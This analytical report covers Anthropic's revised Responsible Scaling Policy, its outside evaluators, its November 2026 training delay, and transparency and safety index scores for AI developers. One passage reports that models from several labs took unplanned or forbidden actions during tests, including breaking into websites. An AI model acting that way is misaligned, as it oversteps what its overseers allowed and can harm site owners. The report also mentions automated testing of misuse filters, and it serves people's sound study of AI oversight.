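This reputation helped Anthropic hire. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, writes that many of the thousands of people it has recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the employers they turned down that this was the reason, and writes that once a few have done so, those employers almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". This is a plausible account of how reputation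 can work through employees, but Amodei has a strong interest in believing it, and he does not say how many recruits cared about the pause.

In a post explaining version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with two successes. The prospect of having to meet ASL-3 pushed the company to build better filters for dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and the company put the ASL-3 safeguards into use in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted similar frameworks "within a few months". Google took eight months, and both companies might have written one anyway. The filters are better evidence of the policy's effect, since Anthropic had to build them to release its strongest models under its own rules.

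### What version 3.0 removed and kept

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. Several former commitments became recommendations.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause training or release | Delay only in two situations |
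| Protecting weights from theft by states | Required at later capability levels | Recommended to the industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Written case that the risk is acceptable | Work towards published goals; the written case is a recommendation |
| ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | In force since May 2025 | Kept, whatever rivals do |

Version 3.0 of the policy also removed the threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It kept the higher threshold, for a model that dramatically sped up AI progress. The company also kept a channel for staff to report violations anonymously, a yearly outside review of whether it follows its own procedures, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance.

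The two situations in which Anthropic still promises a delay both involve "highly capable" models, meaning models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
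- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

If one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, the company will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

Neither situation is likely to arise. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so clear evidence of a safe lead would be hard to get. The other situation requires every competitor to be careful, so a single careless one releases Anthropic from the promise. In a close race with one or two reckless companies, the situation that worries most people, the policy does not oblige Anthropic to wait.

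Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Version 3.1, in April 2026, added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which Anthropic described as mostly a clarification. Version 3.2, later that month, allowed Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

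Version 3.4, in July, redefined the threshold for automated research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. Steady progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. The same version guarantees only 200 employees the full text of risk reports, which all staff with regular clearance previously received. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it was considering a further update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

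### Whether the reasons hold up

Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing the promise is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while the others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

Anthropic also found that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But the tests do not show that the risk is high either, and laboratory trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would prompt other companies and governments to act. Ambiguous results were unlikely to do that, and US policymakers had become more focused on competitiveness and growth.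 A single company may also be unable to put some of the highest safeguards in place. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security able to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible".

The argument about rivals has some merit, but it had just as much in 2023, and the exception in the policy already dealt with it. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Its forecast had changed, and it no longer expected governments to step in before its models reached the dangerous levels. Every other developer can also make the argument about rivals, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

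The difficulty of measurement is a stronger reason. A company that promises to pause at a threshold nobody can locate has a motive to decide each time that it is still below that threshold. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as a further justification for the change, since under the old policy, declaring that it had crossed a threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause.

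Their first reaction to version 3.0 was negative, but they came to view it more favorably as they studied it. They still list several drawbacks. The old promise raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. A report that concludes the risk is too high and then justifies going ahead will not have the same effect. They also argue that if companies really cannot act alone, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation. It could also have made more promises that do not depend on what rivals do, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals.

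In the end they prefer the change to the alternatives they think Anthropic had, which were to keep the promise and fall behind, or to keep it and invoke the exception, with a temptation to understate the added risk. They had never thought a pause likely. If they are right, the public lost little protection in February 2026, but Anthropic had received credit for more than two years for a promise it was unlikely to keep. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, goes further and argues that the policy now rests on trust in the company, since Anthropic can change the terms at any time.

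### The same retreat at OpenAI, Google and Meta

Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Some had already weakened theirs. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, allowed it to keep developing a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was below "critical", the highest of four levels. In April 2025 it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2025 Google DeepMind described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own use of them might depend on what others did. Anthropic's version 3.0, which came a year later, has much the same structure.

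Meta said in February 2025 that it would stop developing a model if it could not bring the risk of catastrophe below its critical threshold. Reviewers who graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute in 2026 found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute campaigns for strong action against AI risk and its reviewers mostly share its concerns, but the changes appear in the companies' own documents.

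The dates make it unlikely that version 3.0 led OpenAI and Google to loosen their promises. But Anthropic had widened its own exception in October 2024, before either company made its change. Anthropic started the practice of publishing frameworks, and it was also early in making its safeguards depend on what its rivals did.

### What the withdrawal cost Anthropic

No one has been able to measure any harm to Anthropic from the withdrawal. The company still came first in the institute's next round of grades, and in November 2026 it raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. Neither fact proves that the withdrawal did no harm, because the company might have done better without it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* notes that on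 the day version 3.0 appeared, the US defence secretary gave Anthropic until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use. Any reaction from customers in the following weeks was therefore partly a reaction to that dispute.

Anthropic visibly lost trust among people who follow AI safety closely when it withdrew the promise. Williams and Freund report that some of them now have less confidence in the company's new commitments. This group is small, but it includes some of the people Anthropic wants to hire.

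A developer benefits from breaking a promise when *G* > *p* × *L*, where *G* is the gain, *p* is the chance of exposure and *L* is the loss if exposed. This rule helps to explain why withdrawing the promise did Anthropic so little harm. Anthropic announced the change itself, so *p* was 1 and only *G* and *L* mattered. Withdrawing the promise let it keep training when safeguards were not ready. That freedom could be very valuable in a race where a few months separate the leaders, and even more so if some of the safeguards were impossible, because the pause might then never have ended. The loss was small because no large rival offered a firmer promise.

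Announcing the withdrawal was also cheaper than breaking the promise in secret. If customers' trust in a developer is worth $1 billion, and exposure of a secret breach would destroy all of it, then an 80 per cent chance of exposure means an expected loss of $800 million. Withdrawing the promise openly costs less than that as long as it destroys less than 80 per cent of the trust. Anthropic's openness is therefore only weak evidence of good faith.

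It is still some evidence, because the company could even more easily have kept the promise in print and judged each new model to be just below the threshold. The tests it described were so ambiguous that outsiders would have found it very hard to prove otherwise, and *p* would have been close to zero.

### Published goals and risk reports

In place of the promise, version 3.0 introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on and considers non-binding. One of the first goals was to develop an in-house method that could find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this goal as completed on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic compared an automated system with the results of reward schemes it ran between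 April and September. The goal was unusually concrete, but Anthropic itself chose it, ran the comparison and announced the result.

Anthropic also promised a risk report every three to six months. These reports cover its public models and some internal ones, and must include an overall assessment of risk, which model cards usually lack. If the company relies on the argument that rivals are as dangerous, it has to explain this in the report, and both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section in which its model Claude reviews the assessment of the risk that models like itself are misaligned.

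The policy requires outside review of a report only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether either condition applies. It has gone beyond this minimum, and in November METR partly disagreed with it in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of the August report and other internal data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

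### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR access to the company similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish all the evidence behind them, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can see the evidence and report their conclusions.

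Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what they cover.

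METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The developers still choose their evaluators. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls the commitment excellent but thinks the companies have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect.

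OpenAI has promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR lets a named outsider check whether the company's account is true, which neither the 2023 promise nor any of the government pledges did. In the terms of the rule, it raises *p* but not *L*. It does not require anyone to stop, and Anthropic could end it, although doing so would attract attention.

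### Crossing the threshold

METR's staff investigated Anthropic's research for 11 weeks before publishing their findings on 5 November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, which is within the confidence interval.

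Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company based this judgement on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. It did not think that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. METR's report may have influenced the decision, but an earlier filing had already warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.

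Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required much stronger safeguards for a model that doubled the pace of AI progress, and required Anthropic to pause if it did not have them. The current policy requires Anthropic to pursue the goals in its roadmap and accept outside review of a heavily redacted report. The hardest test of the old promise would have come within nine months of its withdrawal.

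### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic did slow down, although nothing in its policy required it to. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he explains that the next generation required better alignment and security than the company then had. This is the reasoning of the 2023 policy applied to a single case. Most of the delay is for protecting the model's weights and improving its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

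As a second measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to work on stronger successors, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei calls this an experiment and wants legislation to make all frontier developers wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days. *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* (Tahiti Infos) reports that the company has also moved dozens of employees to safety work and plans to move more than 100 others.

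Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay's effect on AI progress. Its median estimate is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic loses much less than six weeks of progress because its other research continues while the training run waits. The estimate does not measure what the company might gain from the delay, such as weights that are harder to steal, which was the stated purpose.

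The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid automation. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate and thinks the company should stop altogether.

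Outsiders cannot easily confirm that the delay happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is exempt from the 14-day wait. Even this critic believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company's prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR's staff may be able to check both measures from inside.

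The prospectus shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay before METR published its findings and before the company declared its threshold met, so neither event could have prompted it. Reputation may have played a part, since Anthropic was about to sell shares and had called for an industry slowdown in September. But the models had also become more dangerous. Since July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all reported models that took unplanned or forbidden actions during tests, including breaking into websites.

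Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches cautions that the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day as it joined a set of global indexes. The company had released its products on schedule, including two new models on 9 November, but it is holding back the general release of some newer ones until its filters against misuse improve.

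Anthropic had made a longer sacrifice earlier in the year by holding back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost a large part of a lead of several months as a result. Most of the delay came after Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause. It has therefore shown more restraint since February 2026 than its policy requires, but it decides when that restraint starts and ends, and it alone will judge in January whether its next model is ready to train.

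## The Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2023 to 2025

The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares developers on the same questions, including some they would rather not answer, whereas Google and Anthropic each chose what to publish about their safety work. A foundation model is trained on a very large amount of data, and people can adapt it to many uses, so the term covers frontier models and many smaller ones. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and MIT scored ten companies in October 2023 and published further editions in May 2024 and December 2025. Wang and colleagues used the Index's method in their study of the White House commitments.

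The index has 100 indicators, and a company gets one point for each one it satisfies. Companies get points only for disclosure. In the first two editions, for example, a company that disclosed the wages of the people who prepared its training data got a point even if the wages were very low.

### How a company earns a point

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts its indicators into three groups. Thirty-four concern what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and money. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safety tests, and 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

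One indicator requires a company to disclose both the type and amount of hardware it used for the final training run. In 2024 Meta disclosed both for Llama 2, reporting 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In 2025 it reported 7.38 million hours of computing on H100 chips for Llama 4, which does not satisfy the indicator because it leaves out the number of chips. Running 10,000 chips for a month or 5,000 for two months would come to about the same total.

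As in the White House study, two researchers score each company independently. They agreed on 85% of the scores in the first two editions and 89% in the third. Agreement was lower in the White House study, where the promises were worded more vaguely. The researchers judge whether a statement is specific enough, but the method has no step for checking that it is true.

The index's method of collecting evidence has changed twice. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) searched for public information themselves and then let the companies contest their scores. All ten replied, and eight objected to some of the scores. In 2024 the researchers asked each company to write a report covering every indicator. The reports could include unpublished facts, which became public with the results.

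In 2025 only seven companies sent a report. The researchers wrote reports for six others that they considered too important to leave out, and an AI agent helped by searching the same public sources. All 13 companies then received their provisional scores and had a week to respond. The exchanges that followed raised the average score by almost 10 points, and the score of AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, by 19. A company's score therefore depends a good deal on how much work it puts into answering.

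### The scores

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who gathered the evidence | Researchers | Companies | Companies (7), researchers (6) |
| Average | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest | Meta, 54 | BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow (jointly), 85 | IBM, 95 |
| Lowest | Amazon, 12 | Adept, 33 | Midjourney and xAI, 14 |

Nine companies appear in both of the last two editions, and six of them in all three:

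| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |

Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores of the six in 2023 and the lowest in 2025. AI21 Labs gained 41 points over the whole period, even though its score fell in the last year.

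### The rise in 2024

The first two editions used the same indicators, so easier questions cannot explain the 21-point rise in the average score. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report that each company made new information public on 16.6 indicators on average, which added 14.2 points to the average score, about two-thirds of the rise.

The other 7 points or so could have come from several changes. Companies could point the researchers to published facts that the 2023 search had missed, and five of the eight returning companies submitted a different model. The list of companies also changed, but that explains only about 2 points, since the eight returning companies gained 19 on average.

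The new information is good evidence that a public rating can change what companies disclose. During the scoring, AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2, and both it and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed their models' carbon emissions for the first time. It is hard to explain the timing any other way. The change of method was essential, though, because the 2024 edition gave companies a form to fill in and a deadline, while the 2023 edition had only given them a low score.

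Some of the new points were easy to earn. The average score for disclosures about data labour rose from 17% to 50%, largely because more companies stated that they used no outside workers. Excluding those companies, the average was 36%. Scores stayed low or fell where disclosure could expose a company to lawsuits. The score for giving outsiders access to training data dropped from 20% to 7%, which Bommasani and colleagues link to the risk that the data contain copyrighted, private or illegal material.

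### The fall in 2025

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the third edition's results, and its title is only partly fair. The average score fell 17 points from the previous edition, but the average for the nine companies scored in both editions fell 6 points, from 55 to 49. The other 11 points come from changes in the list of companies. Five companies that had averaged about 63, including the top scorer, dropped out, and four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22.

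Harder indicators explain some of the 6-point fall. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were revised and nine stayed the same. Under the old rules, a company got a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, even one as broad as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically targeted in the later stages of training. A few changes made points easier to get. For instance, companies had to name only their five largest data sources, and could get a point by explaining that a supplier held the information.

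The harder questions could account for most of the drops of 2 to 9 points at Amazon, Anthropic, Google and AI21 Labs. They do not explain the drops at Meta and Mistral well, because every company faced the same questions and two companies' scores rose. Meta and Mistral together lost 66 points, more than the net loss of all nine companies.

Mistral also fell because it was scored on a model with downloadable weights in 2024 and on a closed one in 2025, and because it did not submit a report the second time. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, against 25 for the six whose reports the researchers wrote. Some of this gap exists because secretive companies are less likely to take part. On six indicators that outsiders could always check, however, the averages were much closer, at 4.6 points against 3.5. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from facts that nobody outside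 the companies could have found. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024.

Some companies did stop disclosing things that they had disclosed before:

- Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and no equivalent of the list of risky behaviours it had given for Llama 2.
- OpenAI no longer named the provider of its computing power. Its card for GPT-4 had described how reviewers and automated systems caught misuse, but the card for its o3 model said far less.
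- AI21 Labs no longer gave the size of its training data, or the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of training. It had disclosed all of these in 2024.

The AI21 Labs case also makes the 2024 results less encouraging. The company disclosed emissions for one model during a scoring round, but not for its next model.

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward*, applied the same 24 indicators from the 2025 index, all concerning the first stage of training, to 41 models or groups of models. In 24 comparisons between successive releases in the same family, the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Later models lost 38 points and gained 28, a net loss of less than half a point per comparison, which suggests a slow decline. The study covers only models with downloadable weights, so its findings don't extend to GPT, Claude or Gemini. Older models had also had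 more time to accumulate documentation, which may exaggerate the losses.

### IBM's 95

IBM got the highest score in the index's history in the same year that the questions became harder. It satisfied all 34 indicators on what goes into a model, while Midjourney and Mistral satisfied none. It also satisfied six indicators that no other company did. For example, it was the only company to name the sources of its licensed data. It reported that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing and $2 million for the final pretraining run.

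IBM succeeded partly because almost all of its answers followed the format of the sample answers that the researchers gave companies for each indicator. IBM probably also had less to lose by being open, since a $10 million model contains fewer secrets that a competitor would pay for than GPT-4, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build. The Stanford institute that houses the index has partnerships with IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues disclose both and state that neither affected the scoring. Anyone can check IBM's points one by one in the published reports.

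IBM's result shows that a company can disclose almost everything on the list, but not that a leading developer could do so without giving up more than it would accept.

### Why the largest companies are in the middle

The 2025 edition covers five members of the Frontier Model Forum, which scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies share an incentive to avoid a low score but have little reason to stand out with a high one. They know of no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose. But OpenAI and Anthropic got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and OpenAI satisfied only two that Anthropic did not.

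The companies' resources could produce the same pattern even if the companies did not care about the ranking. Their policy staff, who probably helped them in the White House study too, write the usage policies that earn many of the points for what happens after release. The companies also have strong reasons to say little about training. Several are defending copyright lawsuits, and they regard their computing methods as a competitive advantage. Anthropic answered on 27 indicators that the information was proprietary. Google acknowledged on 30 that it did not disclose the information, and argued in some cases that details about computing power could help rivals or attackers reconstruct its methods.

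A high score on this index is a poor signal of care, because a leading developer seems to give away more by earning one than a small developer does, however careful either is. Customers therefore cannot infer from IBM's score of 95 and Anthropic's 46 that IBM takes more care over safety.

The companies rank differently on the safety indicators alone. IBM, Anthropic and OpenAI each satisfied 80% of the indicators on safeguards built into a model. Only four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their model's risks before release and published the results when they released it. Google, which was scored on Gemini 2.5, was not among them.

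### Selling to businesses

The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68. The seven that offer both a consumer app and a service for developers averaged 30, and the two that mainly serve consumers, Meta and Midjourney, averaged about 23. Wan and colleagues explain that businesses that build products on a model take on some of its risks, so they want to know about its training data and safety tests. An ordinary user can do little with such facts. This fits Fung and colleagues' finding that disclosure works when it informs a choice people are already making.

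The pattern is based on few companies, and Amazon, which scored 39, does not fit it well. One company that declined to take part in 2025 said this type of transparency was not appropriate for companies focused on business customers. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice also scored somewhat higher than the rest.

### Whether a score has changed a model

None of the three papers on the index reports that a company delayed, retrained or redesigned a model because of its score. The changes they describe are new disclosures and, in 2024, new internal procedures for preparing the reports.

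One of these disclosures, how companies protect their model weights, bears directly on safety. Protecting weights was the commitment with the lowest scores in the White House study. By the end of 2025, 8 of the 13 companies in the index had disclosed how they do this, and Wan and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the index. The two studies cover different companies, but the comparison supports the view that some companies scored zero earlier because they had not disclosed their protections. It does not show that any company improved its security.

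An older case shows what stronger evidence looks like. In 2018 researchers published an audit showing that face recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii worked much worse for some demographic groups than for others. About a year later, a second audit found that all three had reduced the gaps considerably. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had gaps about as large as the other three had started with. The first audit therefore probably caused the improvement.

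In the same comparison for the transparency index, the eight companies that the researchers had scored in 2023 averaged about 58 in 2024, and the six newcomers about 57. The earlier score apparently made little difference, although the newcomers had chosen to take part and could read the published indicators in advance. A company could improve its face recognition result only by changing the product, but it can improve its transparency score by publishing more about its models.

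Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that companies rarely explain why they change their conduct. They cite a study of another index, which ranked technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression. The researcher read internal documents, interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had clear influence. Similar interviews at AI developers could show whether managers have ever discussed a low score when deciding on a release.

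### No new edition in 2026

By early December 2026 the researchers had not published a fourth edition. *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, still presented the 2025 scores as current in October, and *Whose Transparency is it Anyway* (2026) relied on them in November. The latest scores therefore describe models such as o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, which their developers have since replaced. The third edition took a year to produce. Until the fourth appears, a company that stops disclosing something loses no points for it.

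The next edition may also be harder to interpret. European law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Wan and colleagues expect this to raise scores. They aligned the index's data indicators with the official template for the summary, so higher scores on those indicators would mostly be due to the law.

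## The AI Safety Index and its letter grades

The transparency index rewards only disclosure, whereas the AI Safety Index has experts grade companies' safety practices on the letter scale used in American schools. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for action against large-scale risks from AI, started the index in November 2024 and now publishes it twice a year. The institute says in its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) that competition often rewards profit over safety, and that comparable grades should create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

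### From evidence to a grade

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in July. It covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French developer Mistral, and three Chinese developers, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It uses 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|
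| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing before release | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Benchmark results, privacy, serious incidents, military use | B− |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies, measures and limits risks | B− |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers | B |
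| Information sharing | 10 | Signed commitments, reports of incidents, positions on new laws | B+ |

The institute's staff collected company documents, press reports and benchmark results up to 3 June 2026. They also emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it. The staff then sorted the evidence by domain and added summaries of the relevant Chinese rules. Chinese companies make fewer voluntary promises than American ones, partly because draft laws and government standards already shape what they do.

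Seven volunteers graded the companies. Most are professors or governance researchers, and one runs Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer graded the domains in their own field against a fixed standard. The institute set no weights within a domain, so one reviewer could give the most weight to outside testing and another to the quality of a company's own testing. It averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain scores. An A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts about 0.3.

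### Summer 2026 beside Winter 2025

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 |
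| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 (F) | – |

The average for the eight companies in both editions fell from 1.56 in December to 1.39 in July. xAI and DeepSeek account for about four-fifths of the fall. The average of the other six fell only from 1.71 to 1.67.

The two editions are not strictly comparable, because two of the eight reviewers left after December, one new reviewer joined, and the institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use. The new indicators do not seem to explain the fall. Both are in the current harms domain, where four companies improved their grade and only two did worse. The losses came in risk assessment, governance and information sharing.

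Some of those losses may be due more to the graders than to the companies. DeepSeek and Z.ai each fell from a D to an F in governance, although the institute reports no new failure by either. The reviewers disagreed about how to grade a company that publishes almost nothing about its governance. Some found little to evaluate, while others gave credit for the absence of any reported retaliation against whistleblowers. Replacing one or two reviewers could therefore change such a grade considerably.

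Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B− in the first edition of the AI Safety Index after the company withdrew its promise to pause. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But the reviewers also judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the nine, and this evidently counted for more than the withdrawn promise.

Few readers look at the domains. In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, Krishan (2026) writes that independent experts consider Anthropic the safest AI company in the world, although those experts had given it a C+ and criticised its military work. The institute grades against a fixed standard so that the best of a poor group doesn't look good, but once journalists report the ranking, the company in first place still gets most of the benefit of a good grade.

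### What companies changed after a grade

Meta is the only company whose score rose. It published a fuller safety framework, ran more tests of its models inside and outside the company, and offers rewards to people who report weaknesses that could contribute to a catastrophe. Its grade improved in four of the six domains. Meta climbed from sixth to fourth place, but it would have done so without improving, because xAI and Z.ai both fell below its old score of 1.10.

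The index may have contributed to Meta's improvement, but neither Meta nor the institute has said that it did. Reviewers noticed that Meta took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change in its leadership. The institute also says that Meta and four other companies published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in Europe and the United States approached. Either the new leadership or the deadlines would be enough to explain Meta's longer framework.

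The evidence on whistleblowing policies is a little better. In July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), OpenAI was the only company that had published its full policy, and it had done so only after media reports. That year's survey already included 15 questions about whistleblowing. By June 2026, Anthropic had also published a policy, and Meta and Google DeepMind had disclosed parts of theirs in answer to the survey or published related material. The survey directly caused any disclosures companies made in their answers, but its influence on Anthropic's policy is only plausible, because California's SB 53, which protects whistleblowers at AI developers, took effect in the same period.

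Reviewers found that some companies' treatment of critics fell short of their published policies. They considered Meta's policy reasonable as written but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that forbids a former employee from disparaging it. They saw a similar gap between policy and practice at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud.

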